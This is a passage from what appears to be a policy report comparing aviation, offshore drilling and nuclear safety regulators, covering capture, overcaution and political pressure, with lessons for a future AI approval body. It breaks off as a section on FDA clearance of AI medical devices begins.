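The FAA became slower to approve new designs. Boeing had planned to deliver the small MAX 7 and the large MAX 10 by about 2020, but the FAA had certified neither by the end of 2025. Boeing's new long-range 777X was also due in 2020, but by late 2025 the company did not expect to deliver the first one until 2027.

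Congress was less consistent. The 2020 act set a deadline after which the FAA could not certify an aircraft without a modern warning system, which Boeing had avoided installing on the MAX. When it became clear that the MAX 7 and MAX 10 would miss the deadline, Congress exempted them in December 2022, on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements. The exemption spared Boeing some of the cost of the stricter rule.

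On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 soon after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Boeing workers had removed four bolts from the plug during a factory repair and had not put them back. The fault was in production rather than design, so tighter review of type certificates could not have prevented it. The FAA's administrator, Mike Whitaker, told the Senate that the agency had been "too hands off" and had relied too much on checking paperwork.

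The agency responded much faster than in 2018. It grounded 171 aircraft the day after the accident and let them fly again within about three weeks, once airlines had inspected them. It also limited Boeing to building 38 MAX aircraft a month and sent more inspectors into the factory.

The FAA eased some of these restrictions in 2025. It had itself issued the airworthiness certificate for every new MAX since 2019 and every new 787 since 2022. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing's designees resume issuing them in alternate weeks, and in October it raised the monthly limit on MAX production to 42. It also gave Boeing a three-year renewal of its authority to use designees.

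That same September, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations. In one case, it alleged, a Boeing employee had pressed a designee to approve a MAX that the designee thought did not meet the standards, so that the company could deliver it on time. This allegedly happened in late 2023 or early 2024, several years after Congress had made such pressure punishable, though the FAA did find out about it, which was an improvement on 2016.

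### Whether the FAA became too cautious

Delaying an aircraft usually leads to fewer deaths than delaying a drug. A patient waiting for a new medicine may have no alternative, but an airline waiting for a MAX 10 can keep flying an older aircraft that is also very safe. The costs are mostly extra fuel, higher fares and lost sales, and they can be large. To show that regulators are too cautious, a critic would need to find expensive delays that did little for safety.

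The delays since 2019 don't clearly meet that test. One reason for holding back the MAX 7 was a defect in its engine anti-ice system, which could overheat and damage the engine's casing, and pieces might break off. This was a real hazard, but the FAA let the MAX 8 and MAX 9 keep flying with the same defect as long as pilots limited their use of the system. The stricter treatment of the new model had some justification, since fixing a design before delivery costs much less than grounding a fleet. Boeing had asked for an exemption so that the MAX 7 could enter service before a permanent fix, and withdrew the request only after the door plug blew out.

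The FAA was probably less lax after 2019, but it directed its caution at the problem exposed by the most recent accident. It examined new designs more strictly after the two crashes but paid too little attention to the factory, then tightened its control of the factory after the door plug failed. This fits the theory that officials respond to visible harm. The theory may need qualifying, though, because a long period without accidents can make a possible disaster seem unlikely enough to ignore. In the blame formula, officials may have underestimated p, the probability of harm, even if they greatly feared blame for a crash.

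The FAA may have returned powers to Boeing in 2025 because the company had improved or because pressure on the agency had faded. The FAA moved in small steps and kept inspectors in the factory, as one would expect if it were responding to evidence. But the Trump administration was promoting Boeing aircraft in trade talks at the time, so the government wanted Boeing to sell more planes while it was judging the company's safety.

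## Offshore drilling oversight before and after Deepwater Horizon

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), an Interior Department agency, oversaw oil and gas drilling in US federal waters from 1982 to 2010. It also brought in money from the industry it regulated, whereas the FAA takes no share of Boeing's sales. The MMS sold companies leases, collected the government's share of what they produced, approved their wells and inspected their rigs. By 2010 it was collecting about $13 billion a year, nearly all of the department's revenue.

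### Revenue and safety

At MMS, engineers in Louisiana reviewed permits for wells in the Gulf of Mexico, while separate staff, mainly in Colorado, ran the royalty program. Any pressure to put revenue first therefore had to reach the engineers through their managers, budgets and deadlines.

The national commission that investigated the 2010 disaster found signs of such pressure. The law gave the agency only 30 days to decide on a company's oil exploration plan, and some employees' bonuses depended on meeting deadlines for leasing and approvals. Several of the agency's environmental scientists said managers had played down their findings to speed up approvals. Bob Graham, the commission's co-chairman, said the conflict had led to "revenue trumping safety as a priority", according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*.

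Elected leaders wanted more drilling too. Congress reduced royalties in 1995 to encourage companies to drill in deep water. In *Reform in Real Time*, Carrigan describes a gradual but pronounced shift in political and public opinion before the spill, toward oil production and away from safety and the environment. Less than three weeks before the explosion, President Obama defended his plan to open more waters to drilling by saying that modern rigs generally don't cause spills. An agency that was lenient with drillers was therefore doing roughly what both parties asked, which makes it harder to prove that the industry had captured the agency.

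The agency's resources did not keep up with the industry's growth. The number of producing wells in Gulf waters deeper than 1,000 feet rose from 65 in 1985 to 602 in 2009. The commission found that the agency's budget hit its lowest point in 1996, just as deepwater drilling was starting to grow quickly. By 2010 MMS had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 offshore facilities in the Gulf, or one for every 54. In the Pacific, where drilling was much less popular, it had one for every five.

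The evidence of industry influence is strongest in safety management. After an explosion on the North Sea platform Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required each operator to show in writing that it had identified its major hazards and could control them. MMS proposed in 1991 that American companies adopt safety-management plans, but the industry asked that the plans be voluntary, and the agency agreed. When MMS proposed in 2009 to make four parts of such a plan mandatory, trade groups objected. MMS also took many of its technical rules from the American Petroleum Institute, which was both the industry's standards body and its main lobbying group.

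According to the commission, the death rate per hour worked among offshore workers from 2004 to 2009 was more than four times as high in US waters as in European waters. Many of the same companies operated in both, so differences between firms are unlikely to explain the whole gap, though differences in the work might explain part of it.

MMS staff knew about the alternatives. Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog by a former head of the agency's regulatory program, defends them by pointing to a 1988 overhaul of the drilling rules that already aimed to set performance standards. This makes the agency look more competent, but it also means MMS went more than 20 years without requiring an alternative it understood fairly well.

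### How MMS approved the Macondo well

BP's Macondo well lay under 5,000 feet of water, 49 miles off Louisiana. MMS approved the exploration plan in April 2009 without a detailed environmental review, using an exemption meant for activities with no significant effects. It relied on regional reviews, which had assumed any spill would be fairly small.

MMS also approved and relied on BP's 583-page plan for responding to a spill in the Gulf. In the plan, BP estimated that the worst spill would last up to 30 days, with a 20% chance that oil would reach sensitive parts of Louisiana's coast (The Denver Post, 2010). The plan listed walruses among the local wildlife, although none live in the Gulf, and gave contact details for a scientist who had died in 2005.

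BP changed the well's design in the last week of drilling. At 8:34 p.m. on April 14, 2010, it told MMS that it would line the well with a single long pipe, and the agency approved the change at 8:13 the next morning, according to The Wall Street Journal (2010). BP then sent a correction to the pipe's width, which MMS approved in seven minutes. A BP engineer had called the single pipe the "best economic case" despite some risk that gas could rise around the outside of it.

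A small correction may need only a short review, so those times may be less damning than they look. Later evidence also suggested that the gas came up inside the pipe, so the risk the engineer described probably did not cause the blowout. The single pipe may still have contributed by making the well harder to cement.

An approval on April 16 is more troubling. BP planned to leave the well and return later to produce oil, and it wanted to put a cement plug about 3,300 feet below the seabed. It explained to MMS that a deep plug would protect another piece of equipment. MMS rules normally required such plugs to be no more than 1,000 feet down, but the agency could allow an exception if it was at least as safe. An official approved BP's request in less than 90 minutes, according to the commission's account, reprinted in *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure*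 (2011). The commission could not tell what, if anything, the official had done to check that the plan met the safety requirement.

A deeper plug was riskier because BP planned to set it only after removing more than 3,000 feet of heavy drilling mud from below the seabed. The mud was holding back the oil and gas. Once the crew removed it, the well would depend on the cement at its bottom until the plug was set.

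MMS had no detailed requirements for testing that cement and did not require a negative-pressure test, in which the crew lowers the pressure inside the well to see whether anything leaks in. BP's crew ran one on April 20, but the agency had never specified how to do it or what counted as a pass. The pressure in the drill pipe kept rising when it should have stayed at zero. The crew accepted a mistaken explanation and carried on, which an inspector enforcing every MMS rule could have allowed.

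The well blew out that evening. The explosion and fire killed 11 people and sank the rig, and oil flowed for 87 days. The 2011 report of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling put the spill at more than four million barrels, although a federal court later found that it was 3.19 million. Researchers are still assessing the damage. PBS News' *Marine life dramatically declined in Gulf of Mexico* (2026) describes a study that found that the number of deepwater fish fell steeply in the years after the spill.

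MMS was no better prepared to supervise the response. It had at most four or five employees in Houston overseeing BP's attempts to stop the leak, and one compared the experience to standing in a hurricane, according to Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010). The agency continued to approve drilling plans elsewhere, with 20 more approved after the explosion. The interior secretary's chief of staff told The Denver Post that regulators and companies had assumed that "since nothing had gone wrong, nothing could go wrong".

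### Gifts and job offers

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) was already notorious for misconduct before the Deepwater Horizon spill. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that about a third of the staff in one Colorado program had accepted gifts from oil companies, and that some had used illegal drugs or had sex with industry contacts. The program sold oil that companies gave the government in place of cash royalties, so its staff might have cost taxpayers money, but they did not approve wells or inspect rigs.

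A second report, in May 2010, covered inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana, who did have safety duties. Some had accepted meals, sports tickets and hunting trips from companies they inspected. Such gifts became much rarer after MMS fired a supervisor over them in 2007. One inspector examined four of a company's platforms while negotiating for a job with that company, and reported no violations. Patent examiners similarly favored their future employers, but a missed violation on a platform can kill people. The inspector general also noted that many of the inspectors and company employees had known each other since childhood.

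A different office oversaw Macondo. The commission's chief counsel looked for ethical lapses that might have contributed to the blowout and found no evidence of any, as offshoreenergy (2011) points out in *Noteworthy Macondo finding that has received little attention*. Accounts that blame the explosion in the Gulf on the parties in Colorado therefore overlook the better explanations: weak rules, too few experts and a general expectation that officials would grant approval.

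### The moratorium and the slow permits

In May 2010 the Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling, idling 33 rigs. A judge blocked the order in June, and the department issued a revised one in July, which it lifted in October. The inspector general later found that White House editing had made it look as though outside engineers supported the moratorium, when they had reviewed only the department's safety proposals. The House Oversight Committee's *BP Oil Spill Recovery Effort* (2012) lists three crucial decisions the president faced, including whether to ban only the riskiest drilling practices or impose a broader moratorium.

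The people harmed by the drilling delay were easy to find. The National Commission met rig workers who faced mounting bills and the loss of their homes, although their rigs had nothing to do with the spill. But delaying drilling differs from delaying a drug's approval, because the oil is still there afterward.

Suppose each of the 33 rigs idled by the moratorium cost $400,000 a day, or about $2.4 billion in total over six months. Suppose also that the rigs would otherwise have drilled 50 wells, and that the pause made all of them safe. BP eventually put its own bill for the spill at more than $60 billion. By this rough calculation, the moratorium was worth the cost only if each well would otherwise have had at least a 1-in-1,250 chance of a similar disaster.

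The industry had drilled thousands of deepwater wells and had one such disaster. At a risk of 1 in 4,000 per well, the pause would have saved only $750 million on average, less than a third of its cost. But officials had just learned that both the companies and the rules were worse than they had thought, so they had reason to assume a higher risk. A second blowout would also have been unusually hard to handle because the first was tying up the equipment and experts. The case for stopping was good while the well was leaking but much weaker afterward, at least for rigs that had passed new inspections.

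On February 28, 2011, more than four months after lifting the moratorium, the department approved the first well of the kind it had halted. Companies complained of a "permitorium", and a federal judge called the delays "increasingly inexcusable". The industry was responsible for part of the wait, because the department now required companies to show that they could contain a deepwater blowout, and the industry's new containment system was not ready until February. Some delay was therefore reasonable to close a dangerous gap, but the department was also trying to apply new rules with too few people.

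Officials at MMS went from approving a risky change in 90 minutes to approving hardly anything for months. They had a good reason to be stricter, but they were also far more likely to be blamed for a spill. Both would have slowed approvals, so we can't tell from the slowdown alone how much of it was overcaution.

### The split and the new rules

Less than a month after the explosion, the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, announced that he would break up MMS. A separate office took over revenue collection in October 2010. A year later the department divided the rest into the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which sold leases and reviewed exploration plans, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which approved drilling permits and inspected rigs. The Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016) lists precedents for the breakup, including the creation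 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and of Britain's offshore safety division.

The most important rules came before the department separated leasing from safety. In October 2010, while a single agency still handled both, the government required negative-pressure tests, set stricter standards for cementing and made safety-management plans mandatory after nearly 20 years of resistance. The agency was responding to political leaders, who wanted action after the disaster.

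The split also gave the safety bureau less independence than the commission wanted. ENR reported the commission chairmen's complaint that the reorganized agency's divisions still answered to the same political appointee. The two bureaus also answered to a single appointee. An AI approval body could have the same problem. CAISI, the government's AI testing office, is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American business, so even a separate safety office there would answer to officials who want the industry to grow.

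In *Oil and Gas Management*, Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), told lawmakers in June 2010 that the new system needed technical expertise, sound reviews, enforcement and public access to information as well as independence. Progress on expertise was slow. After the split, GAO found that the department still had limited capacity to identify risks and had trouble hiring, training and keeping staff. In a separate review, GAO found that the department made little use of extra pay to attract engineers and inspectors. The safety bureau also spent years developing a way to direct inspections toward the riskiest facilities, then halted a trial of it in 2016. According to GAO, headquarters had not made proper use of advice from regional staff who had already tried something similar.

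Oversight did improve in some ways. Donald Boesch, a scientist who had served on the commission, told Congress that the department had carried out many of the commission's recommendations for reducing conflicting incentives, and he was also pleased with the industry's new safety center (Boesch 2013). In April 2016 the safety bureau issued a well-control rule that addressed much of what had gone wrong at Macondo. The rule set stricter standards for blowout preventers, the large valves meant to seal a well in an emergency, and required companies to monitor risky wells from shore during drilling.

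The same bureau loosened that rule in 2019. It changed 68 of the 342 provisions, relaxing the requirements for monitoring from shore and dropping a plan to approve the outside inspectors who check blowout preventers. Its director, Scott Angelle, had been a prominent opponent of the 2010 moratorium as a Louisiana official. Most of the rule stayed in place, and some of the changes may have removed costs that did little for safety. The bureau tightened parts of the rule again in 2023, under another president. Its policy had followed the White House both times, even though it did not sell leases.

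### Bringing the agencies back together

On July 10, 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order merging the two bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration. The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* says the split had duplicated management, computer systems and support staff. The office that collects revenue will stay separate, so the merger doesn't fully recreate MMS. Jim Noe, an energy lawyer quoted in Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026), attributed the change to a long-running effort to improve efficiency rather than to pressure from oil companies.

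The order's account of the past is less convincing. It says that reviews of the disaster mainly blamed companies' operational failures, not the way MMS was organized. The National Commission did trace the immediate causes to BP and its contractors, but it also called for fundamental reform of the regulator's structure to protect its political autonomy. An earlier government report, co-written by the agency that succeeded MMS, also mainly blamed companies. WRI's *Government Report on Deepwater Horizon Spill Fails to Recognize Its Own Responsibility* (2011) criticized that report for overlooking the regulator's part.

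Democrats and environmentalists objected that the merger reversed key reforms made after the spill. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) also reports that people who had investigated the old system warned that recombining the bureaus could weaken safety oversight. Senior Democrats asked GAO to examine the merger (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, 2026). But when the plan first came out in April, some members of Congress seemed not to have heard of it, according to *Lawmakers greet remarriage of offshore energy agencies with concern, shrugs* (2026), an article republished by Huffman's office. Sixteen years after the spill, officials had much less reason to fear blame for weakening the system.

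The government was easing other rules as well. In August 2026 the Interior Department proposed changes to its 2016 rule on exploratory drilling in the Arctic, to reduce what it called unnecessary burdens. The proposal was the Trump administration's second attempt to relax those requirements, as Anchondo (2026) notes in *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*.

### Whether separation changed behavior

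The absence of another blowout like Macondo since 2010 is weak evidence that the reforms worked. If the chance of such a blowout was 1 in 4,000 per deepwater well and stayed the same after the reforms, the industry would still have a 69% chance of drilling another 1,500 wells without one.

Spill plans are a better test because they clearly failed in 2010 and anyone can check whether the rules have changed. The safety bureau began trying to update its requirements soon after its creation in 2011. In November 2026 GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas* reported that the rules still dated from 1997, and that as of May a proposal to add the lessons of Deepwater Horizon had stalled within the department. The bureau had also met its target for its most valuable unannounced spill exercises only once in seven years. Officials' reasons for doing fewer checks included a staff shortage and having fewer plans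 to oversee.

On this evidence, the disaster changed the regulator's behavior more than the separation did. New rules on cementing, pressure tests and safety management mattered, and most outlasted the political attention that produced them. The separation mainly gave some officials a job in which safety came first, but without enough staff or the power to issue a rule that the department's leaders didn't want.

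The merger could still remove a useful safeguard. With two bureaus, a safety director who objected to a leasing decision could take the dispute to the assistant secretary who oversaw both, which probably left a record. In the merged agency, a single director can settle the same dispute privately, and under the order that director is expected to advance the administration's goal of "energy dominance" as well as keep the rigs safe.

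## Nuclear reactor licensing in the United States

The United States separated safety regulation from promotion in nuclear power about 35 years before it separated safety regulation from revenue collection in offshore drilling. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which first made commercial nuclear power possible, assigned both promotion and regulation of the new industry to the Atomic Energy Commission. That agency's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), writes in its *History* that a growing number of critics during the 1960s charged that the Atomic Energy Commission's rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant sites were too weak.

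By 1974, supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that one agency should not both promote and regulate it. That October, President Ford signed the law that split up the Atomic Energy Commission, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened in January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The promotional work eventually went to the Department of Energy. Critics had called the old commission too close to the industry, but Congress had ordered it to help the industry grow, so its leniency was not necessarily a sign of regulatory capture.

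In March 1979 about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. Little radiation escaped, but in response the NRC focused much more on operator training, emergency planning and small equipment failures that could lead to large accidents.

### Slow reviews and expensive reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not approve construction of any new commercial reactors between 1978 and 2012, though hardly any companies applied for most of that time. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, counts only three reactors completed in the past 25 years. Critics, including the venture capitalists Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, who both have investments in nuclear energy, blame overcautious regulators.

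The best example for critics who consider licensing too slow is NuScale, an Oregon company that designed a small reactor. It applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for approval of the design at the end of 2016. The NRC finished its technical review in August 2020 and certified the design in January 2023. NuScale said it had spent more than $500 million and two million labor hours preparing the application. Regulation accounted for only part of that, because some of the money paid for engineering and tests that any careful company would have done. But six years is a long time for a young company to wait, and by then NuScale had changed the design to produce more power, which required another review.

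The NRC also charges applicants for its time, at roughly $300 an hour in recent years. In fiscal year 2004, fees covered $546 million of its $626 million budget. Each additional question from a reviewer therefore costs the applicant money and the agency very little.

The harm from delaying nuclear power is hard to see, since nobody can trace a death from coal smoke to a late reactor license. Suppose a reactor would replace a coal plant whose smoke kills 50 people a year, and a longer review delays it by three years, causing 150 deaths. If the worst accident would kill 10,000 people, the longer review saves lives on balance only if it cuts the chance of that accident by more than 1.5 percentage points. A reactor with a 1-in-100,000 chance of such an accident each year has about a 0.06% chance over 60 years, so no review could reduce its risk by that much.

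If the reactor would instead replace a gas plant whose smoke kills one person a year, the delay causes three deaths, and a review that halved the accident risk would prevent the same number. This comparison leaves out climate change and the cost of evacuating a region, but it shows why the case against the NRC depends on what Americans would have burned in place of uranium, which in recent decades has increasingly been gas.

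Cost was a bigger obstacle to new reactors than licensing. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 large reactors, and companies finished two of them, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The agency took about four years to license those two. Building them took more than a decade and cost over $30 billion, more than twice the original estimate. The owners of a South Carolina project with the same design abandoned it after spending about $9 billion. Construction never began on most of the other licensed reactors, because gas was cheap and utilities were unwilling to risk so much money.

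This record shows that the NRC has not refused too many reactors, but it may still have made them too expensive. Safety rules affect the price of concrete, parts and inspections long after the agency grants a license, and companies may never propose a design that they expect to be too costly to get approved. NuScale's first customers, a group of Utah utilities, canceled their project in November 2023 after the expected price of its power rose by half. They blamed the increase mostly on materials and interest rates. The NRC was probably too slow, but faster reviews alone would have added few reactors.

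### Davis-Besse

The same agency could be lenient with a plant that was already running. In August 2001, after inspections at other reactors had found cracked tubes in the lid of the reactor vessel, the NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable plants to check for cracks by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy would have had to shut down its Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for the inspection, and wanted to wait for a refueling stop at the end of March. It told the agency that stopping early could be costly and could cause power shortages, according to CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run*. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant but then agreed to let it run until February 16, 2002.

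In March, FirstEnergy found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid. Leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a lining less than a third of an inch thick, which had started to bulge and crack. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) concluded that the core would probably have melted if the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed.

The NRC's inspector general found that the delay was largely meant to save FirstEnergy money, and that staff seemed to want absolute proof of danger before they would close a plant. The chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected nearly all of this on behalf of a unanimous commission. In his reply, Meserve (2003) called the criticism "Monday-morning quarterbacking" and pointed out that the relevant experts had all agreed the plant could safely run until February, that the cracks were no worse than they had predicted, and that nobody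 at the agency had known about the hole.

Meserve had a point about hindsight, and the delay added less than seven weeks to corrosion that had probably gone on for years. But GAO found that the NRC's risk estimate was flawed and too low, and that even this estimate exceeded the level the agency normally accepted. NRC inspectors had also seen acid deposits on the lid and deposits clogging the plant's air monitors, but hadn't realized what they meant. The agency inspected the plant less because it considered FirstEnergy a good performer. As with the 737 MAX, the company had withheld information from its regulator. In 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million and admitted that employees had misled the NRC.

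In its first 28 years, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered only one operating plant to shut down, in 1987, after finding control room staff asleep. Closing a working plant costs its owner money every day and may leave customers short of power, so the agency hears about it immediately, whereas delaying a new reactor mostly hurts people who don't know they would have benefited. Politicians also pressed for leniency. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici, a strong supporter of nuclear power, threatened to cut the NRC's budget unless it changed its approach, and by 2001 one of the agency's official goals was to reduce unnecessary burdens on plant owners.

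### Faster reviews

Congress tried to speed up new licenses in 2024 with the ADVANCE Act, which passed with support from both parties. The act required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to lower fees for advanced reactors and adopt a new mission statement committing it to regulate in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy.

Reviews were already getting shorter. TerraPower applied in March 2024 to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming. The NRC began its review that May and planned to take 27 months. It completed the safety review in December 2025, under budget, and the commission authorized construction on March 4, 2026, about five months ahead of the original schedule. The review was the seventh of an advanced design that the agency had completed in recent years, all of them on time or early, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Full Speed Ahead* (2026).

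The NRC approved two more projects that year. In September it let the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, build a small reactor at Clinch River after a 14-month review. On November 9 it approved four gas-cooled reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas, after an 18-month review, as Joule Post reports in *NRC Grants Xe-100 Construction Permit for 320 MW Dow Plant* (2026).

Comparing these times with NuScale's six years isn't quite fair, because a construction permit can rest on a preliminary design, whereas NuScale wanted the NRC to settle most safety questions for good. Each of the three projects still needs a separate license to operate. According to Simon August's *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump* (2026), Dow has not yet decided to build its plant.

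### Pressure on the commission

President Trump went much further than the ADVANCE Act on May 23, 2025, when he ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months, reduce its staff and rewrite its safety rules. He also ordered it not to reopen safety questions that the Energy or Defense Department had settled while testing a design, unless new issues arose. Nuclear companies had seen drafts of that day's nuclear orders and been able to suggest changes, according to documents that ProPublica reviewed.

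According to three people cited in *DOGE told regulator to 'rubber stamp' nuclear* (Camacho and Behr, 2025), Adam Blake said in private that the NRC would be expected to "rubber stamp" designs the two departments had approved. Blake worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting office. David Wright, the NRC's chairman at the time, later told senators that he had pushed back on the remark, which he attributed to Seth Cohen, an Energy Department lawyer. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that another person familiar with the meeting said Wright had misrepresented a proposal for the agencies to review designs at the same time.

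Other evidence makes the harsher version easier to believe. According to records ProPublica obtained of a different meeting, Cohen told Energy Department staff to assume the NRC would do whatever they told it to do. He also handed out hats at the NRC from Valar Atomics, a reactor company that was then suing the agency to escape its authority. He stopped after ethics officials warned him that this probably broke conflict-of-interest rules.

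On June 13, 2025, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic NRC commissioner who had spoken publicly about the agency's independence. No president had ever fired an NRC commissioner. The White House said organizations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction". Annie Caputo, a Republican commissioner who had long wanted lighter rules, announced her resignation in July. She cited her family, but people Camacho spoke to believed she was protesting or expected Trump to fire her. In January 2026, Trump made Ho Nieh, a new Republican commissioner, the chairman.

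The NRC also lost 510 employees in the 16 months to May 2026 and hired 59, Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). It had about 2,800 at the start. Many of those who left were senior, and the workload was growing. An agency with fewer experts and a fixed deadline can ask fewer questions, accept more of the applicant's analysis or find more efficient methods. NRC officials credit the quick Texas review to a small core team and close work with the applicant. Outsiders cannot easily tell from the dates alone how much of the time saved came from efficiency and how much from less scrutiny.

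White House control has also caused delays. Since February 2025 the NRC has had to send important draft rules to the White House before publishing them. In May 2025 the commissioners were ready to propose the simpler fusion power rules that the industry wanted, but the draft went to the White House in July and was still there seven months later.

The rules so far are milder than the reported demands. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), a rule that the NRC completed in October 2026 lets companies use test data from projects of the Energy Department and the War Department (the Defense Department's new name), but they must still prove that their reactors meet the NRC's requirements and explain how a commercial plant would differ from the test version. As written, the rule does not make NRC approval automatic. How the NRC applies it will be tested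 when a politically favored company submits a design that another department has already approved and an NRC engineer finds something wrong with it.

The agency has also weakened some of its outside checks. At the end of October it shortened the hearings in which opponents can challenge a license, with a target of about a year for most cases and six months for the simplest. On November 12 it announced that its independent committee of safety experts would concentrate on new designs and the most important hazards. The committee's chairman supported the change, which might save time that experts now waste on familiar equipment. But the people deciding what counts as familiar will be under pressure to finish quickly.

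Whether this amounts to capture depends on what the public interest is, which Carpenter suggests reading from statutes. Congress asked for faster licensing in 2024, so speed alone is not a sign of capture. But Congress never repealed the requirement to protect public health and safety, and it had set up the NRC to keep the people who promote reactors from judging them. The companies' role in editing the orders is fairly good evidence of intent and action. It would support a charge of capture if the changes made reactors less safe than the law requires, which nobody has yet shown.

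### Trump v. Slaughter

Hanson called his dismissal illegal, and under the law as courts then understood it, he had a strong case. Congress had allowed presidents to remove an NRC commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. It had given members of many other agencies similar protection, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision that President Franklin Roosevelt could not fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission over policy disagreements.

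The Court overruled that decision on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, another case about a fired trade commissioner. It held by six votes to three that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, so he must be able to remove the people who exercise it for him. Congress cannot protect the heads of agencies that exercise this power from dismissal at will, even in an agency with several members, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*. On the same day, the Court refused to let Trump remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, signaling that the central bank has a special constitutional status.

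The NRC issues licenses and enforces rules, so the Supreme Court ruling that gave President Trump new power over independent agencies almost certainly applies to it. Clark, Cheuk and Farah (2026) report in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* that critics immediately named the NRC as a possible target. Less than two weeks after the ruling, the last three members of the Election Assistance Commission, a separate body, had resigned or lost their jobs.

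A president who has the power to remove commissioners can influence an agency without firing anyone. In September 2025, the NRC's two Democratic commissioners told a Senate committee that Trump might remove them at any time if they crossed him, including over safety rules. A commissioner who expects to be fired for refusing a reactor the president favors will put more weight on lost benefits, regardless of what the public thinks about accidents. The same power could make an agency stricter under a president who disliked nuclear energy.

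A new AI approval body would have the same weakness. Congress could give it several members from both parties, long terms and its own budget, but the president could still dismiss any member over a vote. The body probably could not claim the Federal Reserve's exception, because deciding whether a company may sell a product is ordinary executive work.

Congress would have to rely on other protections, such as writing a specific safety standard into the law, requiring the agency to publish its staff's findings before a decision, and letting courts overturn approvals that ignore the evidence. These would make interference more visible and sometimes reversible, but they would help less if reviewers gradually became less thorough. A company that has been refused approval also tends to have an easier time getting into court than people who fear a future accident, because the company can easily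 prove that the decision hurt it.

### A correction or a loss of independence

Supporters of the changes argue that the NRC badly needed them. The agency wrote its rules for large reactors cooled by ordinary water, and some make little sense for new designs. A plant buried in the ground may not need a fence of a certain height, and several small reactors with modern controls may not each need the same number of operators. Brett Rampal, a consultant who supports nuclear power, told ProPublica that the agency had been "frozen in time". In the supporters' view, the administration is speeding up a change that both parties had already voted for.

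Opponents of the overhaul argue that the NRC's independence helps keep reactors safe. Investigators of the 2011 Fukushima disaster partly blamed a cozy relationship between Japan's regulator and the nuclear industry, which had let companies underestimate the danger from a large tsunami. Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists calls the overhaul an experiment to test whether regulation was what held nuclear power back. Scott Morris, who spent more than 32 years at the NRC and voted for Trump twice, supports deregulation but thinks political appointees can now influence safety decisions, which he considers dangerous.

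Many people in the industry accept part of both arguments. Judi Greenwald, whose Nuclear Innovation Alliance wants faster approvals, thinks the White House did not realize how much the NRC was already improving. She wants the White House to restore some of the agency's independence. Mark Nelson, a nuclear consultant, says in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s overhaul of Nuclear Regulatory Commission spurs fears of more delays* that a strong NRC protects companies from endless lawsuits. If judges and neighbors stop trusting the NRC's reviews, a quick permit could be worth less to the company that holds it.

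The timing of the faster reviews supports the milder criticism. The NRC was finishing reviews ahead of schedule before the May 2025 order, so it apparently could have become less cautious without losing a commissioner or so many experts. The order may have shortened the two later reviews further, but the time saved looks modest compared with the decade or more it took to build Vogtle.

As with deepwater blowouts, years without an accident would not settle the dispute. If 100 reactors each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of a serious accident every year and weaker oversight doubled that risk, the chance of ten years without an accident at any of them would fall only from 90% to 82%. Inspection findings, equipment failures and disagreements among staff would reveal a problem sooner, if the NRC keeps looking for them. In March 2026 it approved a scaled-back inspection program, and some employees have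 told reporters that they now hesitate to raise concerns the White House might dislike.

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 and in January will take over the committees that oversee the NRC. They can hold hearings and demand records, but they cannot stop the president from removing commissioners. The NRC will face harder decisions when the owners of the new plants apply to operate them. The owners will have spent billions of dollars by then, and a refusal would leave a finished reactor idle.

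## How the FDA has cleared medical devices that use AI

The FDA typically clears an AI medical device in about five months, while the NRC took six years to certify NuScale's reactor design. The FDA approved the first such device, a system for rechecking Pap smears, in 1995, and no other Western approval body has been reviewing AI products for as long. Most of these devices help radiologists read scans, for example by marking a possible tumor or moving an urgent case up the queue. The FDA is economists' standard example of an overcautious regulator because of its record on drugs, but it asks for much less evidence about these devices than about drugs.

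### Three routes to market

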